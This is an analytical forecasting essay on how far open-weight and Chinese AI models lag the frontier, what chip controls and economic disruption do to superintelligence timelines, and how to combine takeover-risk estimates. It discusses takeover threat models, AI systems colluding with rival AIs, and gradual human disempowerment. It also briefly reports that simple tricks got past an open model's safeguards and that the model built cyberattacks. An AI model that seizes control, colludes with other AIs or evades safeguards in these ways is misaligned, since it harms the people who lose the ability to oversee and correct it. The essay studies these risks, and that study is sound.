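Open-weight models are about three months behind public closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a public closed model had first matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

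Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its files on 4 November. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so any single figure depends on when it is measured. If a better open model came out every three months, and each was two months behind at release, the lag would range from two to five months and average three and a half. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

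The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimates a gap of six to seven months by comparing closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the gap for older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

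Estimates of China's lag vary more. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind when it tested the model in April 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on one popular index, which heavily weights agent tasks and short coding problems. The same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty.

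Those figures all measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A scenario usually depends on how long the follower will take to become as good as the leader is now, which can be longer if the leader is improving faster. In July, the same analysis forecast that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Claude Mythos Preview in late December, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it in April. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot had matched a later and stronger Claude model by early November, so the forecast gap may have been too long. But the two analyses used different indexes, and Kimi might do worse on Epoch's.

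### What public comparisons miss

Public comparisons miss the models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, while the public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, around 9 June. That is a delay of three and a half months. Followers also use their models privately before releasing them, so only the difference between the two delays matters:

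real lead = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If a follower's public releases trail the leader's by three months, and the leader waits three and a half months to release a model while the follower waits one, the leader's real lead is five and a half months. A leader that stopped releasing its best models could get far ahead without any change in the public lag.

Public benchmarks may also understate how far the followers lag, since developers can train for tests they can see. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.

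A lag in months also doesn't measure how many copies each actor can run. Someone who downloads a SAR gets its skill but not the chips to run the millions of copies that a software intelligence explosion needs. Open-weight users could therefore misuse a SAR long before any of them could use it to start their own takeoff.

### The lead as a share of takeoff

Suppose one developer gets a SAR in mid-2028 and its nearest rival gets one three months later. When the rival starts, the leader is halfway to superintelligence if takeoff lasts six months, but only a twentieth of the way if it lasts five years. The table repeats this calculation for other lags. The first lag is invented, because the leading American companies' public scores are too close to estimate one.

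| Lag | Length | Share of a six-month takeoff | Share of a five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between leading American companies (invented) | 1 month | 17% | 2% |
| Best open-weight model | 3 months | 50% | 5% |
| Open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6.5 months | All of it | 11% |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | All of it | 12% |

One way to count the actors that matter is to include everyone whose lag behind the leader is less than a quarter of the takeoff's length. In a six-month takeoff the cutoff is six weeks, and only the leading American companies qualify. In a five-year takeoff it is fifteen months, so the Chinese companies also qualify, as does anyone with a good open-weight model and enough chips. A quarter is arbitrary, but with today's lags most other fractions would also give a much higher count for the slow takeoff.

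These shares assume steady progress. If progress accelerates, a three-month lead covers a growing share of it. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months and all ten take about ten months. If a rival starts three months after the leader, the leader's AI is already twice as efficient as the rival's at that point. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, the rival has made just over three, and the leader's AI is about a hundred times as efficient. If the same ten doublings took five years at a steady pace, a three-month lead would never exceed half a doubling, or about 1.4x.

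The same lead could make one developer dominant or gain it almost nothing. Even a hundredfold advantage in software might not be immediately decisive, because the leader would still need a way to act in the physical world and its rival might have nuclear weapons.

### Whether one actor can win a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo once argued that one actor could pull decisively ahead even in a slow, widely shared takeoff. Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough for one power to conquer the rest. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete ten years later. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and technology companies quite often have leads that long. A single company can also keep secrets for a few years more easily than a whole economy can keep them for decades.

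In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to take over the world), he later withdrew a key step because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 30 unpublished ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a month, so the company is three months ahead. If general progress makes the rival ten times as fast, the same 30 ideas give the company a lead of only nine days, and it would need 300 to stay three months ahead.

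The hundredfold example is different because the rival sped up only as its own AI improved. Kokotajlo compares that case to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. For AI, the wind would be published research, open-weight models and research tools that the leader sells to everyone. A company that automates its research in secret gets little of its speed from these shared sources and does not speed up its rivals.

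The conclusion could still be right. Kokotajlo thinks it would probably be enough for one company to do about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also points out that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for example by lobbying with AI's help. Christiano, who had criticised the original argument, agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but did not think a company could.

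Google DeepMind's recovery suggests that leads are hard to keep. According to Tadepalli, its public models went from far behind to roughly level in about six months. A five-year takeoff would leave time for about ten such recoveries, whereas a six-month takeoff would be over by the time a rival caught up. A scenario with one winner after a slow takeoff therefore needs an explanation of how the winner kept its lead, perhaps by owning most of the chips or by getting a government to hold its rivals back.

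### What a later date does to the number of actors

More time lets any given level of AI spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best AI from a year or less earlier. To use invented numbers, suppose the first SAR costs $10 billion to train and the cost of training an equally good one falls by two thirds each year. It would cost $1.1 billion after two years and $41 million after five, which many universities and criminal groups could afford.

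Followers can also copy stronger models. One of the cheaper ways is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In November 2026, the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stealing a model's files would be faster still, because the thief would have no lag.

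But these forces spread AI that already exists. If the SAR arrives in 2033 instead of 2028, many more people will hold AI as good as the best of 2028, but the SAR may still start out in one or two companies. The number of companies that have it at first depends on the cost of staying at the frontier. If a leading training run cost $1 billion in 2026 and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $2.2 trillion in 2033. Long before then, most developers would have to drop out, merge or rely on a government. Open releases could also stop if nobody could afford to give away such an expensive model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly argues that the long-term prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability.

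The number of actors therefore depends on why the SAR is late, as the length of takeoff did. If it is late because it needs an enormous number of chips, few actors will be able to build one. If it is late because researchers were missing one idea, dozens of companies may already have enough chips and nearly good enough models, so they could build one too once the idea leaks.

If the delay is a deliberate slowdown by American companies, their rivals' sources of progress matter too. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capabilities into those developed at home and those that come from the US through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. Suppose a Chinese company is 8 index points behind and gains 14 points a year. If the American leader stops, the Chinese company catches up in about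 seven months. If half of the Chinese company's progress came from copying American advances, and those advances also stop, it takes about fourteen months.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Chip controls reduce the number of actors who can train or run the best models. American export rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

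Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That implies it now has a major release about every six months. If each new model is two months behind when it comes out, Moonshot's lag currently grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. With a year between releases, the lag would grow to fourteen months and average eight. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure of up to nine months for Chinese models.

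If Moonshot's lag grew from five months to eight, then in a six-month takeoff it would get its SAR after superintelligence arrived instead of just before. In a five-year takeoff, the same increase would raise its lag only from 8% of the takeoff's length to 13%. China's overall lag would probably grow less than Moonshot's, because other Chinese companies would release models between Moonshot's releases. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a rotating cast of dozens of Chinese developers, compared with three American champions.

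The rule's effect also depends on when the SAR arrives. It could be large in 2027 or 2028, because China can't replace the lost chips that quickly. By 2040, Chinese chip makers would have had more than a decade of customers who couldn't buy elsewhere, and might have caught up. The rule doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded, whatever the date.

### Dominance, balance and misuse

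A long lead and a fast takeoff produce one dominant system. That system could take over as in the brain-in-a-box story, or as in the fast takeover that Christiano described in November 2026, which starts inside one company. (Christiano's older stories are gradual and involve many AIs.) A small group could also use an obedient AI to seize power. If takeoff is fast, controls that lengthen the lead make both kinds of takeover more likely, though they may also give the leader time to be careful.

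Short leads and a slow takeoff produce a balance among rivals. Each can use its own AI to monitor the others and defend itself. But each also has a reason to cut corners on safety, and their AI systems might make deals with one another, as the American and Chinese ones do in *AI 2027*. Production web and other scenarios with many AIs start from this kind of balance.

Widespread misuse requires dangerous AI to reach the public before much stronger AI exists to defend against it. In Ana and Ben's example, if open-weight users get a SAR three to seven months after the first company, they get it between about October 2028 and early 2029. On Ana's timeline, superintelligence arrives in January 2029, when misuse of a SAR would hardly have begun. On Ben's, takeoff lasts six years and superintelligence arrives in mid-2034, so people could misuse a SAR for more than five years before then.

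AI well short of a SAR can already do some of this damage. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Z.ai's open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

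During those five months, the selected organisations that Anthropic had given early access to its model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The length of a lead also determines how long defenders have to prepare before everyone else gets the same ability. An AI can find a flaw in minutes, but a hospital may need months to install the fix, so faster AI progress doesn't make a five-month lead more useful to defenders.

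## Placing economic disruption before or after superintelligence

AI can disrupt an economy long before it can do AI research on its own. Employers may hire fewer people in occupations where AI does much of the work. Output may grow faster than pay, so that a smaller share of income goes to workers. Data centres use chips, electricity and money that other industries want. If data centres earn too little, the losses to their owners and lenders could cause a crash. By late 2026 there was some evidence on all four effects, but AI's part in each was smaller or less certain than the headlines suggested.

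### Jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; first released in August 2025) is the best-known evidence of job losses. It uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and sorts their occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the gap among the young came from less hiring, not more departures.

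AI may not have caused all of this. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate work instead of to help them do it, which suggests AI played a part. But exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT. In the main regression, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Controlling for education may remove part of AI's real effect, though, because AI may be best at what colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

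Even if AI caused the whole gap, few jobs are missing so far. The two exposed groups made up 57% of the young workers, who were less than 10% of the sample. If those groups had also grown 10%, total employment would be at most 1.2% higher (0.57 × 0.21 × 0.10). Halving the gap to account for education lowers that maximum to 0.6%.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revision of the 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, compared Danish workers who used AI chatbots with those who didn't. It linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had changed neither pay nor hours by more than 2% on average. Young people's employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged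 chatbots than at those that didn't.

The Danish result seriously weakens the claim that AI is replacing young workers but doesn't rule it out. Suppose one accounting firm adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins customers from a rival that hasn't adopted it. The first firm can handle the extra work without new staff, and the second has less work, so neither hires. Comparing them shows no effect, even though AI caused both decisions. Firms might also stop hiring because they expect better AI soon. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before coding agents became widely useful.

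The newest studies mostly agree that any effect of AI on employment comes through hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that American unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people there took longer to find work, not because they were losing jobs faster. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that used AI heavily was not significantly different from that at other firms. General weakness in hiring could explain some of this. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) noted that American job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero over the previous year.

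Two studies of new graduates seem to conflict, but they could both be right. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among the graduates most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved to lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. If the most exposed graduates were a fifth of the total, a 5-point fall among them would lower employment among all graduates by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. Graduates who took lower-paying jobs also wouldn't count as unemployed.

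### Productivity and the workers' share

American output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and growth over the year was 2.4%. The Bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower, so revisions could hide a modest effect from AI.

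Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Growth over the past year was only 0.1 points above that 2.3% average, and about three of the years it covers came before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve economists also conclude that AI has had a small effect on productivity and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. AI could still have had a large effect if productivity growth would otherwise have slowed, but nobody has shown that it would have.

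Workers received 52.7% of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour grew 2.4% while hourly pay grew only 0.7% after inflation. If firms' prices rose in line with consumer prices, this gap alone would have cut workers' share by about 0.9 percentage points. Since AI has had little measurable effect on productivity, automation by AI probably explains little of the fall. The AI boom may have lowered the share in another way, because chip designers and cloud companies earn large profits with few employees.

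### Data centres and shortages

Investment in AI has had a clearer economic effect than AI's use at work. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. This spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the effect of the excess. In the model, it raised GDP by only 0.3%, because equipment worth about 1% of GDP was imported. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes people richer and more willing to spend, brought the total GDP gain to 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

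All of that 0.6% comes from spending on AI and betting on it. The estimate leaves out any benefit from using AI, so the investment boom can't serve in a scenario as proof that AI is already transforming work.

The boom has also caused shortages. Carollo and colleagues report price rises for memory chips and other data-centre supplies, and find that AI has raised prices enough to increase overall inflation. With the economy already at full employment, extra demand tends to raise interest rates, which hurts housebuilding. According to Furman, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. After adjusting for costs, spending on factory construction fell 22% in a year. Some of these declines would probably have happened without the boom.

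### A crash

A crash becomes more likely if investment keeps growing faster than the income that has to pay for it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that American data centres will require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be a larger share than the canal, railway or telecommunications booms took. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet are on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash their businesses bring in for the first time.

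This spending must earn roughly $184 billion a year after electricity and staff, assuming that all $800 billion goes on campuses with the cost breakdown Van Nieuwerburgh gives. He attributes about two thirds of a campus's cost to computing equipment and the rest to property and power. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest twenty, replacing them takes about $107 billion and $13 billion a year respectively. Investors who want 8% a year would need another $64 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had only passed $100 billion in July. The five companies have other customers too, and AI revenue has been growing several-fold a year, so the investment could pay off quickly, though it would fail just as quickly if growth stopped.

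Borrowing determines how far the losses spread. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion. If the owner borrowed $33 billion of that and the campus then lost a quarter of its value, the owner would lose its entire investment and the lenders would lose about $2 billion. If the owner had borrowed $10 billion, the lenders would lose nothing. Companies increasingly finance data centres through leases, joint ventures and private loans, which increase borrowing and make it harder to see who would bear a loss.

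In Furman's simulation, the end of the boom reduces growth by half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is far milder than a recession. This estimate is probably near the low end. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model handles the financial system poorly and can understate effects. The model treats a fall in investment as roughly the reverse of a rise, but a fall can also bankrupt lenders, who then stop lending to everyone else.

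### Two orders of events

If superintelligence had arrived in 2027 after a six-month takeoff, economic statistics would have shown almost no sign of it beforehand. At most about 1% of jobs would have been missing, nearly all of them young people's, and productivity would have looked much as it had since 2019. The statistics are also published late. The revised figures for July to September 2026 came out on 8 December. On Ana's timeline, takeoff runs from mid-2028 to January 2029, so officials would get the revised figures for the first full quarter of takeoff about a month before superintelligence.

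If superintelligence arrives later, economic disruption has time to affect politics first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has removed 0.5% of jobs by the end of 2026, and that governments start to act when losses reach 4% and need two years to set up a response. If losses double every year, they reach 4% at the end of 2029 and the response is ready at the end of 2031. If losses double every two years, the response is ready at the end of 2034.

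| Superintelligence arrives | Losses double every year | Losses double every two years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 (Ana) | 3 years before the response | 6 years before |
| January 2034 (Ana, with the SAR five years later) | 2 years after | 1 year before |
| Mid-2034 (Ben) | 2.5 years after | 6 months before |

The date of superintelligence affects how much economic disruption comes before it, even if takeoff still lasts six months. Weaker AI has already begun to disrupt the economy, and each year of delay gives that disruption another year to spread. If AI diffuses slowly, less disruption occurs before superintelligence, so people get less warning of it. Diffusion scenarios rarely mention this disadvantage.

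However, a response to job losses may not reduce the risks from superintelligence. Voters who have lost work might want retraining, a tax on AI profits or a ban on AI in their profession. None of these would directly make an AI's aims safer or a laboratory more secure, but they could help indirectly if setting them up gave governments staff who understood AI and the legal power to inspect companies. Years of unemployment could also weaken governments or bring to power ones that cared only about beating a rival country. A scenario with late superintelligence therefore needs to include what people blamed for the disruption and how they responded.

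### How disruption moves the date

The economy also affects when superintelligence arrives, because AI companies use revenue to buy chips and to persuade investors to pay for more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, an annualised growth rate of 81x. Todd did not expect this to last, partly because there weren't enough chips to serve that many customers.

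Chip rental prices are another sign of demand. They had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but rose 30% over about four months in early 2026. Todd estimates that an H100, a common AI chip, rents for around $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so the price could rise a lot if AI workers become as useful as office staff. High prices encourage companies to build more chips, but in the meantime they make research more expensive. After a 30% rise, a laboratory with a fixed budget can rent 23% fewer chips.

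To see how much the economy could move the date, suppose a SAR needs 100 times today's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If training compute also triples each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and the SAR arrives in 25 months. If AI companies were richer and quadrupled training compute each year instead, the SAR would arrive 3 months sooner. The next table shows the delay if a crash stopped training compute from growing.

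| Growth in training compute stops | Delay if software still improves 3x a year | Delay if software slows to 2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 25 months | 55 months |
| In one year | 13 months | 29 months |
| In two years | 1 month | 2.5 months |

The second column is probably too optimistic, since researchers need chips for experiments. The third may be too pessimistic, because a crash wouldn't destroy existing chips, and a company with cash could buy or rent them cheaply from bankrupt owners. Either way, a crash matters a lot if the SAR is still far off and hardly at all if it is close. A crash could delay the SAR much more than a stronger boom could hasten it.

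In 2026 the evidence favoured a continued boom. The five large companies were on course to double their investment from about $400 billion in 2025, and neither a shortage of money nor public opposition had stopped them. But spending more than their businesses brought in made them more vulnerable if lenders became less willing to lend. Public anger had hardly had a chance to affect investment, because few people had yet lost work to AI.

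Regulation can delay AI's use without delaying its development. Kapoor and colleagues, who want institutions to change faster, cite resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice as examples of people protecting existing arrangements. Such rules reduce what AI companies can earn, and eventually how many chips they can afford. A limit on training runs or new data centres would affect when superintelligence arrives much more directly. If a writer uses a crash or a political backlash to explain why superintelligence comes late, the rest of the scenario should include the effects, with fewer chips, poorer companies and more laws than in a scenario where superintelligence was simply hard to build.

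### Losing control without superintelligence

Disruption could also become a permanent loss of human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, but much of their influence comes from being needed, and AI that can replace them removes that influence. This could happen even if no AI plots against people and each one does what its owner asks.

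People earn money by working, and companies make what people with money want. As AI does more of the work, a smaller share of income goes to wages, and companies have less reason to serve wage earners. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions that AI makes faster and better will tend to lose customers to one that delegates them to AI. Managers may see the danger and still delegate, because refusing alone would ruin their company without changing the outcome.

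States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so people can resist by striking, refusing orders or leaving. A government that raised 80% of its revenue by taxing wages and workers' spending would have a strong interest in keeping workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If 80% came from a few AI companies instead, and AI ran the offices and the weapons, neglecting citizens would harm the government much less. Governments that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, though even they need people as soldiers and officials.

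Culture changes as people invent, repeat and drop ideas. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend to spread less, because those people suffer and others notice. If AI systems write most of what people read, keep them company and talk mostly to one another, ideas could spread because they suit the AI systems or the companies that run them. People might come to think it natural, or even kind, to leave decisions to AI.

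Changes in the economy, law and culture each make the others easier. AI companies can pay for lobbying and media, new laws can let AI own property or run firms, and people who trust AI will object less to both. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that fixing one system at a time might fail, and that people could permanently lose their influence.

People could live without wages if they owned the machines. Pension funds and other shareholders would receive the profits, and a government could tax those profits to pay everyone an income. But ownership is unequal, and Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT appeared. Property and public payments also depend on a state that continues to enforce them, so people who live on them have less power than people whose work others need.

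Retired people are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians court them. So people don't lose their influence as soon as they stop working. But pensioners live in states that still need younger people's work, and most of them earned their claims on the state when it needed their own work. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a state needs hardly any of its citizens to work.

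People may also remain useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that earlier waves of technology ended with people still employed and real wages higher. There are early signs of something similar with AI. In the Danish survey, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output. This is good evidence about AI whose output needs checking, but much weaker evidence about TED-AI, which could also do the new tasks.

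The objection that seems strongest to me applies only if AI systems really do what their users want. People can then ask the systems whether humans are losing influence and how to stop it, and the systems could help them negotiate agreements to take steps that no single company or country would risk alone.

An AI that serves one company faithfully will still help that company replace people, so it isn't enough for each AI to behave well. Somebody also has to use AI to address the shared problem of companies replacing people, while people still have the power to carry out the AI's advice.

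Gradual disempowerment takes years, so the date matters a great deal. As a crude measure, suppose that people's position becomes hard to recover once workers' share of output falls below 20%, an arbitrary threshold. Starting from 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026:

| Fall in workers' share per year | Share drops below 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 point, close to the past year's pace | 2059 |
| 3 points | 2037 |
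| 5 points | early 2033 |

Ana's superintelligence arrives in January 2029, before any of these dates, so people are more likely to lose control through a sudden takeover or to a small group that commands the AI. Ben's arrives in mid-2034, which is after the threshold only in the fastest case. If superintelligence arrived in 2045, two of the three cases would already have passed the threshold, and the point of no return could have come years before anyone built a superintelligence.

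Later superintelligence also gives people longer to respond, and it may not bring much disempowerment if AI stays too weak to replace most workers. People would still have jobs, pay taxes and be able to strike. The risk of disempowerment is greatest if AI becomes roughly as capable as TED-AI in the early 2030s and then takes another decade or more to reach superintelligence. Although this slow takeoff would give people more time to prevent a sudden takeover, it would also give them longer to make themselves unnecessary by replacing workers with AI.

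## Combining the estimates in one set of scenarios

The date, the length of takeoff and the outcome affect one another, so a forecaster can't estimate each alone and multiply the results. It is safer to estimate the date first, then the chance of a fast takeoff for each range of dates, then the risk of takeover for each combination of date range and takeoff speed.

### A worked example

The table combines the estimates using invented inputs. Its dates are for the SAR, because takeoff starts then. Sorting by the date of superintelligence would mix up when the SAR arrives with how long takeoff lasts, since a SAR in 2028 with a six-year takeoff would fall in the same band as a SAR in 2033 with a six-month takeoff. For simplicity, the SAR eventually arrives in every scenario.

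| SAR arrives | Chance that takeoff is fast | Takeover risk if fast | Takeover risk if slow | Takeover risk for the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 60% | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| 2029–2035 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 18% |
| After 2035 | 30% | 20% | 8% | 11.6% |

The last column weights the two risks by the chance of each kind of takeoff. For the earliest band, that is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15%, or 30%.

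Two forecasters, Carla and Dan, accept all the estimates in the table but disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. Carla assigns probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% to the three bands, so her estimate of the overall risk is 0.6 × 30% + 0.25 × 18% + 0.15 × 11.6%, or about 24%. Dan assigns 20%, 30% and 50%, so his estimate is about 17%.

Now suppose Carla keeps her dates but lowers the chance of a fast takeoff to 20% in every band. The risks by band fall to 20%, 14% and 10.4%, and her total falls to about 17%, which matches Dan's. To reach that total by changing only her dates, she would have had to move 40 percentage points of probability out of the years before 2029.

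Her change of mind about takeoff is also large, because she previously gave a fast takeoff a 51% chance overall. But a change of that size is realistic, since Kokotajlo and Erdil were about that far apart on whether a large software intelligence explosion would happen within three years. Someone who wants to know how worried to be should therefore spend at least as much time on takeoff as on the arrival date.

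The date matters in this example because an early SAR makes a fast takeoff more likely, and because either kind of takeoff is more dangerous when it comes early. If the chance of a fast takeoff were 40% in every band, Carla's estimate would be 21% and Dan's would still be 17%, so about a third of the gap between them comes from the link between date and takeoff speed. If the two takeover risks were also the same in every band, say 30% and 10%, everyone's estimate would be 18%, whatever date they expected.

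The invented table of five takeover conditions came close to that, with a risk of 12–14% whichever date one chose. Before arguing about the date, forecasters should check whether the other probabilities differ between the bands. A forecaster who can't give a reason for a difference should probably use the same figure for every band.

### Where the risk comes from

Three date bands and two kinds of takeoff make six paths. The next table gives the chance of each path and how many percentage points it adds to the total risk.

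| Path | Carla: chance | Carla: risk added | Dan: chance | Dan: risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028, fast | 36% | 14.4 | 12% | 4.8 |
| By 2028, slow | 24% | 3.6 | 8% | 1.2 |
| 2029–2035, fast | 10% | 3.0 | 12% | 3.6 |
| 2029–2035, slow | 15% | 1.5 | 18% | 1.8 |
| After 2035, fast | 4.5% | 0.9 | 15% | 3.0 |
| After 2035, slow | 10.5% | 0.8 | 35% | 2.8 |
| Total | 100% | 24.2 | 100% | 17.2 |

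Dan thinks a late SAR with a slow takeoff is by far the most likely path, but an early SAR with a fast takeoff contributes the most to his risk estimate. If he wrote scenarios only for the futures he expects, he would leave out the largest source of risk.

The table can also show how Carla and Dan should update if 2028 ends without a SAR. Both drop the top band and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Carla's risk falls to 15.6% and Dan's to 14%, so the gap between them shrinks from seven points to less than two. This assumes that the other rows stay the same, but they might change because by then everyone would know more about why the SAR was late.

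"Takeover" here excludes gradual disempowerment, which is more likely when takeoff is slow. Suppose that a slow takeoff after 2028 carries a 10% risk of gradual disempowerment on top of the takeover risk. Carla's total rises to about 27% and Dan's to 22.5%. Dan's rises more because he expects a slow takeoff after 2028, and the gap between them falls to a little over four percentage points. How much the date matters therefore depends partly on which bad outcomes the forecaster counts.

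A fuller set of scenarios would also cover adoption, the number of actors and economic disruption. Adding a yes-or-no question for each of these would turn six paths into 48, which is far too many to write up. One solution is to leave them out of the tree and take them into account when estimating each path's risk. Another is to list all the combinations and discard most of them.

### Published sets that vary the date

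The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, took the second approach. Its researchers listed 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the others. This gave 512 combinations of answers. The researchers then ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that didn't fit together, such as an escalating AI race between the US and China without automated AI research. Ruling out one pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations. This method takes little work, accounts for links between factors, and requires no probabilities.

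Some of the rulings also removed combinations that weren't contradictory. The researchers left out worlds with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because they thought such worlds unlikely. They also assumed that, without an international agreement, one developer couldn't be a year ahead while America's lead over China was under a year. But by their own definitions, both would be true if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone. The number of remaining combinations therefore doesn't show how likely a kind of future is, and the Centre chose not to assign likelihoods.

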